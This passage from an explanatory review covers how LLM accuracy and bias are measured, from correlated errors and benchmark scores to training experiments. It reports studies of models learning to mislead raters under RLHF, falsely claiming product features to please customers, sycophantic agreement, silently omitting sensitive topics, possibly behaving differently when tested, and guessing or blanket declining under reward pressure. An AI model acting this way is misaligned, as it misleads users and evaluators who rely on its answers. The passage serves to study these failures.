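Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, found a case where the assumption of a positive J failed for every model tested. They asked seven freely downloadable models to judge whether candidate answers to reasoning problems were correct, and compared the judgments with human labels. Each model judged two sets of problems under three prompts, giving 42 combinations of model, problem set and prompt. One prompt withheld the reference answer, so the model had to solve the problem itself. With that prompt, on the harder set of problems, all seven models had a J of zero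 or below. An estimator that assumed a positive J ranked the answers worse than chance in those seven combinations and no others. The result shows that adding models to a panel need not make the assumption safer. It doesn't indicate how often the strongest models fall below chance, because the models tested were fairly small and the researchers turned off extended reasoning wherever they could.

### When models share errors

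Whether the models make errors independently affects the conclusions more than the number of models does. Suppose three models are each right 85% of the time, and a user trusts an answer when all three agree.

If three models each answer 85% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent, all three are right on about 61.4% of the questions (0.85³) and all three are wrong on about 0.3% (0.15³). They therefore agree on about 61.8%, and their unanimous answers are right about 99.5% of the time. If their errors are identical, they agree on every question and are right 85% of the time, so the second and third models add no information.

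It might seem that the user could tell these cases apart by how often the models agree. That works for the two extremes, but a mixture is harder to detect. Suppose all three models share a misconception that makes them wrong on 10% of the questions, and their errors on the rest are independent and rare enough that each model is still 85% accurate overall. Compare them with three models that are each 95% accurate and have fully independent errors:

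| | Shared misconception | Fully independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each model | 85% | 95% |
| Questions on which all three agree | 85.8% | 85.8% |
| Unanimous answers that are right | 88.3% | 99.98% |

If half the claims are true and errors fall equally on true and false claims, the rates of all eight patterns match to within a tenth of a percentage point. A user would have to ask a very large number of questions to notice any difference, and even then a slight change in the assumed accuracies could account for it.

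Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove a general version of this. If models may share errors in any way, their answers put no limits on the proportion of true claims, no matter how many models answer or how often. Each pattern of answers could be equally common among true and false claims. The overall rate of each pattern would then be the same whatever the proportion of true claims, so any proportion from 0% to 100% would be consistent with the answers. A 95% confidence interval that allowed for this possibility would have to cover that whole range at least 90% of the time.

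Chen and colleagues show that it doesn't help to assume that true claims get at least as many yes answers as false ones. The assumption is mild, since few people would believe that a good model's answers have nothing to do with the truth, but it still allows true and false claims to get equally many. They also drop the assumption of independence for language models in particular, because the models share training text, tests, machine-generated data and post-training methods.

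Repeated answers from one model to the same question are an extreme case of shared error. Zhang and Martinez collected ten judgments of each item from each model, 52,500 in all. On the easier set of problems, ten judgments carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. They estimate that no number of repetitions on that set would have carried more information than two independent judgments.

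They then used the standard method, which treats these judgments as independent, to compute 95% intervals for the rate at which each model accepted wrong answers. None of the 42 intervals contained the rate computed from the human labels. The method also underestimated the total error rate all 42 times, because it treated consistency as accuracy. A version that allowed for correlation between repeated judgments did better on the easier set, where 19 of its 21 intervals contained the right rate, but those intervals were about twelve times as wide.

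Disagreement between models reveals more about their errors than agreement does. When two models give opposite answers to the same yes/no question, one of them must be wrong, even if their errors are correlated. If they disagree on 20% of questions, their error rates add up to at least 20%, so at least one of them is wrong on at least 10%. When they agree, both may be wrong, so a user who sees only outputs can prove that some errors exist but cannot set an upper limit on how many.

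### Carrying a known score to new questions

Developers usually have an answer key for some questions, but users ask different ones, and a model's score on the questions with known answers may not apply to them.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) study this problem for classifiers in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They imagine an analyst who knows everything about the old cases, including the correct answers, but sees the new cases without their answers. They prove that, without further assumptions about the classifier, she can work out its accuracy on the new cases only if what she knows also determines how the correct answers there depend on the visible features. Finding the accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible way to answer the questions.

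A made-up clinic shows why. Of 1,000 patients last month, 100 had flu. Eighty of these had a cough, and so did 180 of the other 900. A simple program flags everyone with a cough as a flu case. It wrongly flagged 180 people and missed 20, so its error rate was 20%. This month 500 of 1,000 patients have a cough, and nobody has tested them. At least three explanations fit:

- There is a flu outbreak. Flu causes a cough as often as before, but half of the patients now have it, and the program's error rate is still 20%.
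- A neighbouring practice has started sending over its coughing patients. A patient with a cough is as likely to have flu as before, and the error rate is 36%.
- Dusty air has made people cough. Only 100 patients have flu, as before, and the error rate is 44%.

The program's outputs are the same in all three cases. Garg and colleagues use a more technical example of the first two explanations to show that any method that gives the right error rate under one must give the wrong rate under the other. No single method can therefore work for every kind of change.

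The researchers nevertheless offer a method, which uses the classifier's stated confidence. If the classifier errs on 20% of the old cases, they find the confidence level below which 20% of those cases fall. The share of new cases below that level is their estimate of the new error rate. On a range of image and language tests, this was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. It depends, however, on confidence keeping roughly the same relation to correctness when the data change. The researchers acknowledge that the method must fail for some changes, and an analyst cannot tell from the new outputs whether she faces one of them.

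The same caution applies when one model judges another. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) examines this problem for agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps. A judge's error rate can depend on the record of steps it reads, so a rate measured on one agent cannot be assumed to hold for another. The paper recommends correcting for the judge's errors only when the measured cases cover the agent being evaluated, and otherwise reporting a range of possible results.

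### What checking buys

Checking a random sample of answers can put an upper limit on a model's error rate. If a user checks n randomly chosen answers and finds no errors, she can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. This is because a model with error rate e has a (1 − e)ⁿ chance of making no errors in the sample, and that chance falls to 5% when e is about 3/n. With no errors found, the limit is about 10% after 30 checks, 1% after 300, and 0.1% after 3,000. A single error among the 300 would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

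This calculation requires a random sample and correct checks, but no assumptions about how the model works or whether its errors resemble those of other models. A user who checks only the answers that are easy to look up learns only about those answers.

Checking a random sample also puts a bound only on the overall error rate. Suppose 2% of the questions concern a popular myth. A random sample of 300 would contain about six of them, and finding no errors in those six is compatible with an error rate of up to 39% on that subject. A user who cares about the myth has to sample questions about it separately.

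Choosing between the two mirror-image solutions can take even fewer checks. Suppose three models' answers show that one of them is either 90% or 10% accurate. If three of its answers are checked at random and all are correct, that result is 729 times as likely at 90% accuracy as at 10% (0.9³ ÷ 0.1³). When a model's accuracy is close to chance, the two solutions are close together, and a few checks may favor the wrong one. Zhang and Martinez saw this happen with models whose J was about 0.16. After they supplied correct labels for 5% of the items (five to seven items), six of fifteen fits still ranked the remaining items in reverse order.

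Labels were more useful for estimating the overall share of correct answers. In the seven combinations where J was zero or below, supplying 10% of the labels cut the average error in that estimate from 27 percentage points to 4. In the other combinations, it fell from 12 points to just under 3. Zhang and Martinez note that these figures somewhat overstate the gains, because they chose the labelled items so that the mix of right and wrong answers matched that of the whole set. The labels did not help them tell which of the unlabelled items were correct.

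Checks can also give useful limits when the models share errors. Chen and colleagues show how to do this with minimum accuracy figures instead of exact ones. Suppose checks establish that a model says yes to at least 80% of true claims and no to at least 80% of false ones. If it says yes to 40% of the questions, the share of true claims must be between 25% and 50%. This range is wide, but it holds whether or not the models' errors are independent, and without the checks it would run from 0% to 100%.

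Some questions, such as the one about the town's new bus line, can't be checked. Suppose a user can check 30% of a model's answers and finds that 95% of those are right. Those correct answers contribute 0.30 × 0.95, or 28.5 percentage points, to overall accuracy. The other 70% of the answers could all be wrong or all be right, so overall accuracy could be anywhere from 28.5% to 98.5%.

This range is 70 points wide because nobody can check 70% of the answers. Checking more of the checkable answers would make the 95% more precise but would not narrow the range. If we assume that the uncheckable questions are no easier for the model than the checkable ones, the upper limit falls to 95%, but the lower limit stays at 28.5%. Raising the lower limit requires a reason to think that the model does reasonably well on the uncheckable questions, such as that both kinds of questions call for the same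 skills. The 95% alone doesn't provide that reason, so users should judge it on its merits.

### Bringing in other knowledge

These impossibility results apply to outputs alone, and most users know something else as well. Medical researchers have long estimated the accuracy of diagnostic tests without a perfect test for comparison. Evans (2022), in *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data*, points out that this is the same problem as judging a classifier without an answer key. Good prior knowledge of how common a condition is, or how accurate the tests are, may make the estimates more precise.

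Logical contradictions can also reveal errors. If a model says that a clinic is open every day of the week and also that it is closed on Saturdays, a user who doesn't know the clinic's hours can still tell that at least one answer is wrong. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, combined logical constraints of this kind with the assumption that classifiers are more likely to be right when they agree. Their estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracy on four real data sets. The assumption about agreement held well enough there, but shared errors undermine it, and logical constraints can't detect false answers that are consistent with each other.

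Knowing the share of claims that are true can sometimes be enough to determine the direction of a model's errors. The number of false affirmations minus the number of false denials equals the number of yes answers minus the number of true claims. Suppose a user has only model B's answers, 40% of them yes, and then finds a government survey showing that half of all clinics open on Saturdays. The model therefore understates Saturday opening by ten percentage points. She can correct the total, but she still can't tell whether a yes makes a particular clinic more likely to be open, because J could be anything from −0.8 to 0.8.

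## Tests of released models where the answer is known

A tester with an answer key can count a model's mistakes and see in which direction they lean, which a user who sees only the outputs cannot do. Most published tests measure only the number of mistakes.

### Common misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests models on 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief, so a model's wrong answers are expected to lean toward that belief. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answered that you may develop arthritis.

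Lin and colleagues call this an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that is likely given the text the model learned from. They contrast it with errors that the training text does not make likely, such as GPT-3's answer of 14,812 when asked to multiply 1,241 by 123 (the product is 152,643). A model that learned its text better should make fewer errors of this second kind but repeat more popular myths. Since larger models generally learn their text better, the researchers expected them to do worse on questions about myths.

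TruthfulQA uses questions picked to be hard for one model, the largest GPT-3. It tested a first batch on that model, threw out the questions the model consistently answered correctly, and kept 437. It then added another 380, written with that experience but not tested on the model first. The collection therefore concentrates on questions GPT-3 was likely to get wrong, so the error rate on it doesn't show how often GPT-3 was wrong in general.

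GPT-3 with its best prompt gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, while a person with internet access and a suggested two minutes per question scored 94%. The 58% overstates GPT-3's performance, because Lin and colleagues counted any answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, even "No comment". Only 21% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, while 42% were informative and false. So two-thirds of its informative answers were false, compared with about one in fifteen of the person's. Changing GPT-3's prompt had a large effect on how often it was truthful but not on how often it was both truthful and informative, which suggests that the better prompts mostly made it more evasive.

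Larger models did worse. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. The smallest GPT-3 model's answer to what happens if you smash a mirror was just "You smash a mirror", while the largest model's answer was that you will have seven years of bad luck.

That example points to a possible flaw in the comparison, since small models may avoid falsehoods by saying very little. The researchers also ran a multiple-choice version, which prevents evasion by comparing the probabilities each model gave to true and false answers. Larger models still did worse, no model significantly outperformed random guessing, and most scored below it. A score below chance is a lean away from the truth, like a negative truth-tracking score. Larger models did better on control questions that had the same sentence structure but no misconception behind them, so the form of the questions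 probably didn't cause their worse scores on the original questions.

The finding that larger models are less truthful came from models trained mainly to imitate text, and it does not describe today's assistants. Lin and colleagues suggested training models toward a goal other than imitation, and developers have since made that standard practice. As Kalai and colleagues reported, such training has reduced common misconceptions. The test's questions and reference answers have also been public since 2021, so a current model may have learned the answers in training. The design is still useful because a question that pits the truth against a known falsehood can detect a lean that a question about an obscure date would miss.

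### Wrong answers and refusals

Newer tests of factual accuracy mostly cover facts that are hard to recall. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* describes one such test, which Google built on earlier work by OpenAI. The test has 1,000 questions with short answers, such as a date, a person or a place. A second model grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

Declined answers need their own category because the percentage correct alone would mix up knowledge with willingness to guess. Given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Haiku therefore could not have scored above 18%, however much it knew.

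In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models, with every question, that this is a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong, and asking for their single best guess. When it re-evaluated some models this way, the average share of questions that they declined to answer fell from 15% to under 1%. The new scores compare knowledge more fairly, but the discarded ones were a better measure of how often a model would mislead a user who had not asked it to guess.

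Accuracy on this test has risen quickly. Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both figures are the developer's own and date from before Epoch AI changed the instruction.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, introduced a benchmark that penalizes wrong guesses. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so declining costs nothing, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores zero. The company also reports a "hallucination rate", whose name is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right:

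hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined)

Artificial Analysis (2026) found that when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one instead of declining 92% of the time. The rate for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, was 51%, with no loss of accuracy.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revision launched in October 2026, ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first on net score, with 54. Claude Fable 5.1 ranks first on accuracy, with 68%, and has a net score of 46. Net score is accuracy minus the percentage of wrong answers, so Fable answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%, so its accuracy a satisfies a − 0.11 × (1 − a) = 0.54, which gives about 59%.

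| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Declined or partly right | 10% | 37% |

(The second column adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

Fable gives more correct answers, whether through more knowledge or more successful guessing. But about 24% of its definite answers are wrong, compared with 7% of Carbon's, which matters to a user who cannot check them. Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, and Fable is better only if the harm is less than about half the good.

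A low hallucination rate is not enough by itself. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis listed a small model, MiniCPM5-1B, as having the lowest rate, 1%. A model can reach that figure by declining almost everything it doesn't know, even if it knows very little, which is the same "No comment" problem as in TruthfulQA. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on version 1.1, at 4%, but it is not among the top three on net score, which means it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

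All these numbers go out of date within months. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the leading models scored slightly above zero. The top score had reached 44 by the time Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6 Astra in first place. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, but the leader still reached 54.

None of these scores measure which way the wrong answers lean. About 22% of the answers in SimpleQA Verified are dates and 19% are numbers, so a researcher could count how many wrong dates are too early and how many wrong numbers are too high. An even split would suggest random error, and an uneven one would reveal a lean.

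### Favoritism toward world leaders

*Do language models favor their home countries?*, an audit in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, tested for bias in a particular direction. The researchers asked four models to rate six political leaders from 1 (very unfavorable) to 5 (very favorable) on the economy, international relations, human rights and the environment. The models were GPT-4o-mini and Grok from the United States, Mistral from France and DeepSeek from China. Sample sizes ranged from 1,200 for DeepSeek to 10,000 for Mistral. All four models have successors.

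The four models mostly did not prefer their own country's leader. All four rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy favorably, and Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump unfavorably. Mistral did not rate Macron higher than the other models did. Grok rated Zelenskyy very favorably, contrary to the stated views of Elon Musk, whose company built it. DeepSeek was the only model to rate Xi Jinping favorably overall, and it rated him higher when the questions were in Chinese, but it still rated Macron higher than Xi.

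The researchers think much of this probably comes from the models' training text. DeepSeek's developer reports that 46% of the model's training documents were in English and under 6% were in Chinese.

There is no established correct score for Macron's economic policy, so a favorable rating alone does not show epistemic bias. The audit therefore also tested whether models agreed with false stories that glorified or attacked the leaders. For GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, the more favorably a model rated a leader, the more readily it agreed with falsehoods glorifying that leader. The link was weaker for attacks. GPT-4o-mini agreed with those much less often, and DeepSeek's output on attacks against Xi and Macron was censored.

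Because these errors lean one way, a user who asked about many rumors would come away thinking too well of the leaders the model favors. The user would also be better protected from false attacks than from false praise. The researchers suggest that this difference comes from safety rules against abusive language, which would block insults but not flattery.

The truth-tracking score, J, depends on how often a model accepts true claims as well as how often it accepts false ones, so an auditor needs both rates. Suppose a model accepts 40% of false stories that praise a leader. If it accepts 90% of true ones, its J on praise is 0.5, and it can tell the two apart fairly well. If it also accepts 40% of true ones, its J is zero, and it is responding only to the praise.

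When the researchers asked DeepSeek to rate Xi, its intermediate reasoning routinely included references to avoiding "sensitive topics" such as Taiwan, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, and its final answer then left them out. A reader who saw only the answer would have no sign that anything was missing.

### Answers that depend on who is asking or speaking

Tests usually don't describe the person asking the question. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Elinor Poole-Dayan, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a small version of Llama 3 questions from TruthfulQA and a science test, along with short biographies that varied the user's education, fluency in English and country of origin. Accuracy fell when the biography described someone less educated or less fluent in English, and fell most when it described someone who was both. Claude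 3 Opus also declined about 11% of the questions from less educated users who were not native English speakers, compared with under 4% when there was no biography.

A model that is less accurate for some groups of users shows both social and epistemic bias, and the usual checks for either could miss it. An auditor looking for insults or stereotypes might find none, and one measuring accuracy would see only the average across users. If a model were right 92% of the time for three quarters of its users and 84% of the time for the rest, its published score would be 90%.

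The study does not establish why accuracy fell. The models may have shown a form of sycophancy, giving people the answers they associate with someone like them. They may also have simplified their answers and lost accuracy in doing so. All three models are from 2024, so the result is a good reason to test current models the same way, but it is not evidence about how current models behave.

Models' ratings of an argument can also depend on who is said to have made it. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) reports a preregistered study, with its design made public before data collection, in which models rated the strength of fixed texts attributed to different organizations. GPT-6 Sol rated a national security argument 0.64 out of 1 on average when it was attributed to College Republicans, a conservative student organization, and 0.36 when the same text was attributed to CODEPINK, an antiwar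 group. For a civil rights argument, the attribution made almost no difference (0.72 and 0.74).

A general dislike of CODEPINK would have lowered both of its ratings. Loi thinks it's more likely that the model rates an argument lower when it doesn't fit what the source would be expected to say, although the study didn't isolate that cause.

There is no answer key for the strength of an argument, so the study does not show which of the two ratings was wrong, or that either leaned away from the truth. Loi also points out that paying attention to sources is sometimes reasonable. If a claim cannot be checked, it may matter that the person making it has something to lose by making it. That is a reason to trust the speaker's word more or less, but the models were supposed to rate the reasoning in a fixed text, and the speaker's stake doesn't make that reasoning better or worse.

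### Expert audits of news answers

News changes too fast for a fixed answer key, so auditors have to rely on experts to grade answers. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, graded about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common were serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attribution, which affected 31% of the answers. Major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, affected 20%.

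The share of answers with major accuracy problems was less than half of the 45%, which is sometimes mistaken for the share of false answers. An entirely true answer could still count toward the 45% if it credited the wrong newspaper. Bad attribution still harms someone who wants to verify an answer, since they would usually look up the source first.

The audit's strength is its range of languages, because most tests of factual accuracy are in English. But the graders worked for news organizations, which have a stake in how assistants use journalism, and the error rate depends on how strictly they graded. The headline percentages also don't measure whether the errors lean in one direction. For that, the journalists would have had to record, for example, whether invented details made a government look better or worse. The assistants have since been updated, so the percentages apply only to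 the 2025 versions.

### From tested questions to other questions

Answer keys exist only for questions people have already settled, and a test contains a small, unusual selection of these. SimpleQA Verified started from questions chosen to be difficult for GPT-4 and partly filtered them to be difficult for three later models. A score of 72% on such questions does not mean that a model gets 28% of ordinary questions wrong. When Artificial Analysis dropped the easy questions from AA-Omniscience, most scores fell, although the models had not changed.

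Tests with known answers are even weaker evidence of how a model handles questions without them. The date of a battle probably appears somewhere in a model's training text, but whether a town's new bus line will pay for itself does not. Recalling a date and making a forecast are different skills, though they may be related. A model that declines to give a date it doesn't know might also admit uncertainty about the bus line, but a test of dates cannot establish that. Developers who use answer keys to improve their models also get no such feedback on questions that lack them.

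### Behavior during a test

Relying on a score also means assuming that the model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it has become more common for models to tell the two apart.

An earlier version of Loi's paper seemed to offer evidence that noticing a test affects how models judge arguments. In 26 exploratory conversations, Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o rated short policy arguments that an auditing program attributed to various politicians and organizations. In eight of the conversations, the ratings stayed the same regardless of the named source. Loi proposed that the models had noticed the test and suppressed their usual response to the source.

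Loi withdrew that explanation in October 2026. The wording that might have given the test away also appeared in conversations where the ratings varied a lot, and the records do not show why some ratings stayed flat. They also contain no ordinary conversations to compare with the tests. Loi still considers test detection a possibility worth studying, because if models showed less bias during evaluation, audits would underestimate it.

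Recognizing a test of plain fact cannot give a model knowledge it lacks, but it could change how readily the model guesses. Epoch AI's added instruction, only a few sentences long, nearly eliminated refusals, which shows how sensitive guessing can be to the prompt. If a model guessed more freely when it recognized a test, the test would overstate its rate of wrong answers in ordinary use, and if it became more cautious, the test would understate it. A researcher could check for this effect by hiding the same questions in realistic conversations and comparing the results.

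### Errors in the answer key

Answer keys contain mistakes, sometimes many. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026), an update to its collection of very hard mathematics problems, addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI audited 138 problems from that benchmark, which tests whether a model can repair software, and found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of them. Models often failed the audited problems, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. The flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which made models look worse than they were.

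Answer keys for everyday facts seem to be more reliable. Lin and colleagues gave an outside reader 100 TruthfulQA questions, each with one true and one false answer, and the reader disagreed with the key on 7% of them. They suspect that some of these disagreements were the reader's mistakes.

If 7% of a test's answer key is wrong, a model that always gives the true answer will score 93%. A model that scores 98% must be matching some of the key's mistakes, perhaps because the key was in its training data. Epoch AI suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct was exposed to SimpleQA Verified during training. Artificial Analysis guards against this by keeping some of its questions private. Across 86 models, scores on its public and private questions differed by 0.2 points on average, so memorizing the public questions does not seem to have inflated the results much.

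Keeping test questions private does not help when the answer key and the model are wrong for the same reason. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* points out that FACTS, a set of tests from Google, relies on Wikipedia for the correct answers to its questions about remembered facts. Models commonly learn from Wikipedia too, so they can repeat its mistakes and be marked correct.

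## Experiments that change training and measure accuracy

Testing a released model can show that it repeats myths or guesses too often, but not why, because the results reflect the combined effect of everything the developer did in training. To find a cause, researchers change one part of a model's training or instructions and compare its accuracy before and after. If they keep everything else the same, the change must explain any difference.

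The size of the difference is harder to generalize to other models. Researchers mostly retrain small, freely available models and train them toward one goal at a time. A company trains its assistant in many rounds, some of which may counteract the effect under study. A 20-point drop in accuracy in an experiment shows that that kind of training can push answers away from the truth, but the lean in any released model could be larger, smaller or absent.

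### Raters who cannot check

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people approve of. If those people can't tell right answers from wrong ones, the model may become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this idea in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave a small model, Llama 2, questions about long stories. Each question had two possible answers, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. They then applied RLHF with two reward models, one based on people's judgments of such arguments and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. In a separate experiment, a second small model wrote computer programs and earned a reward for passing the two easiest tests, which roughly imitated how people check code. Finally, 35 people had three minutes to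 judge each story answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program.

| Task and reward | Rise in outputs that people approved | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

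RLHF made the outputs barely more correct. Before RLHF, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending one answer and end by defending another, which exposed the error. Afterward, the arguments were consistent and sometimes included convincing but invented statistics. The wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

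Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the code. During training, the program had cut the stories to about a tenth of their average length. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no story. When Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with general preferences, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

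They then repaired that experiment by using a newer model, giving it and the reward model the whole story, and having the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but took most of the story away again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not rerun the other two experiments or repeat the human evaluation, so it remains open how much more convincing the wrong answers would be in a realistic setup. (The programming experiment also cut its inputs, but only in about a third of cases.)

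The original study's first author told Chandna and colleagues that the study deliberately withheld the story from the reward model, because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help. A reward model without the story is in the same position as a rater who cannot check, so the two studies together still support the basic idea. Training taught the model little about the right answers when the reward did not depend on the story, and a lot when it did. But the original results are weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, in which raters usually have more information. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

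*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured the direction of the errors. The researchers simulated an online shop in which the customer could see only the products' prices. The customer asked for a feature, and the researchers controlled whether the assistant knew that the cheapest product had the feature, knew that the product lacked it, or had no information about it. They compared a small model, Llama 3 8B, before and after RLHF aimed at immediate customer satisfaction. The table shows how often the assistant claimed that the product had the feature.

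| What the assistant knew | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, the truth-tracking score, J, fell from 0.76 to 0.30. Among 1,000 products with the feature and 1,000 without it, false claims that a product has the feature would rise from 118 to 679, while false denials would fall from 37 to 12. Nearly all the errors after training favored the sale.

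Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model "believed" from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that it had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than confused about it. This resembles the indifference to truth that Frankfurt called bullshit, but the model's errors leaned strongly in one direction because the reward favored one kind of falsehood. The experiment rewarded only satisfaction, so a developer who also rewarded accuracy would probably see a smaller effect.

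### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user appears to believe or want, even when the user is wrong. The direction of the errors depends on the user. A sycophantic model agrees with one person who thinks a safe food is dangerous and with another who thinks a dangerous food is safe. A test that averages over such users, or never states what the user believes, could show no lean.

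Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when RLHF makes this tendency stronger. In an idealized form, RLHF changes how often a model gives each possible answer according to the formula

new probability ∝ original probability × e^(β × reward)

where β measures how strongly training pushes toward high rewards. Agreement with a false belief therefore becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(β × reward) than correcting answers do.

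Suppose this value is three times as high for agreeing answers. A model that originally agreed with a false belief 30% of the time would then agree 56% of the time, but a model that originally agreed 1% of the time would agree only 3% of the time. Sycophancy therefore grows most on questions where the model was originally unsure. Because the formula is exponential, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can increase sycophancy when β is large, even if correcting answers have the higher average reward.

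The researchers tested how often publicly available reward models favor answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a mistaken belief to each, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

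They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the final answer more sycophantic on the questions where agreement scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others. This is good evidence that the reward causes the change, since the procedure was the same for both groups of questions. Companies' private reward models may favor agreement more or less often than the public ones.

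Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might reward agreement. Raters may like answers that sound supportive, or they may share the user's mistaken belief and mark down the answer that corrects it. Asking raters to be less swayed by tone could help with the first problem but not the second. The researchers also derive a correction that subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. Developers must know which beliefs are false to apply it, so it doesn't directly help with questions that nobody can check.

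A mild challenge that contains no information can still change a model's answer. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking "Are you sure?" changed answers in 4–11% of cases. Some of those changes may have corrected mistakes, so the rate of new errors may be lower. But this is still a problem for users who ask "Are you sure?" to check an answer, because a model that treats every challenge as a sign of error will sometimes abandon a correct answer.

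### Tests that reward guessing

Even without human raters, training can also favor confident answers if developers optimize models for the tests Kalai and colleagues criticized, which give no credit for "I don't know". Suppose two models take a 100-question test and each knows 60 of the answers. On the other 40, the first says "I don't know" and the second guesses, with a 25% chance of being right each time. The second model would score 70 on average, compared with 60 for the first.

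| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score if wrong answers cost nothing | Score if each wrong answer costs a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Guessing model | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 |

The guessing model would score ten points higher on most current tests, so a developer who chose between the two by score would release the one that gives 30 false answers. Kalai and colleagues think that adding special tests for hallucination won't solve this as long as the tests developers care about most still reward guessing.

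*KARL* (2026) found that rewarding only correct answers improved accuracy but stopped models from ever declining to answer, which led to many hallucinations. Giving one point for a correct answer, zero for declining and minus one for a wrong answer often caused the opposite problem, with models declining every question. A model that is right 30% of the time early in training loses an average of 0.4 points per answer, so it scores higher by declining. Once it stops answering, it no longer earns the rewards that would teach it to answer well.

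Rewarding models for saying "I don't know" can work if developers choose the rewards carefully. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, especially in larger models. Both studies trained models on questions with known answers, and neither shows how far the models' caution extends to questions without known answers.

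This work explains why a model would sound overconfident, but not why its guesses would lean toward one answer. That lean needs another cause, such as a popular myth or a user's opinion that favors the answer.

Even a model whose internal probabilities are accurate can mislead people through its wording. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) imagines a model that assigns a probability of 70% to each of 50 answers and gets 35 of them right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but if it states every answer without expressing doubt, users can't tell that three in ten are wrong. DeVilling attributes such wording to raters who mark down uncertainty. The paper is philosophical and doesn't test that explanation.

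### Training for warmth and persuasion

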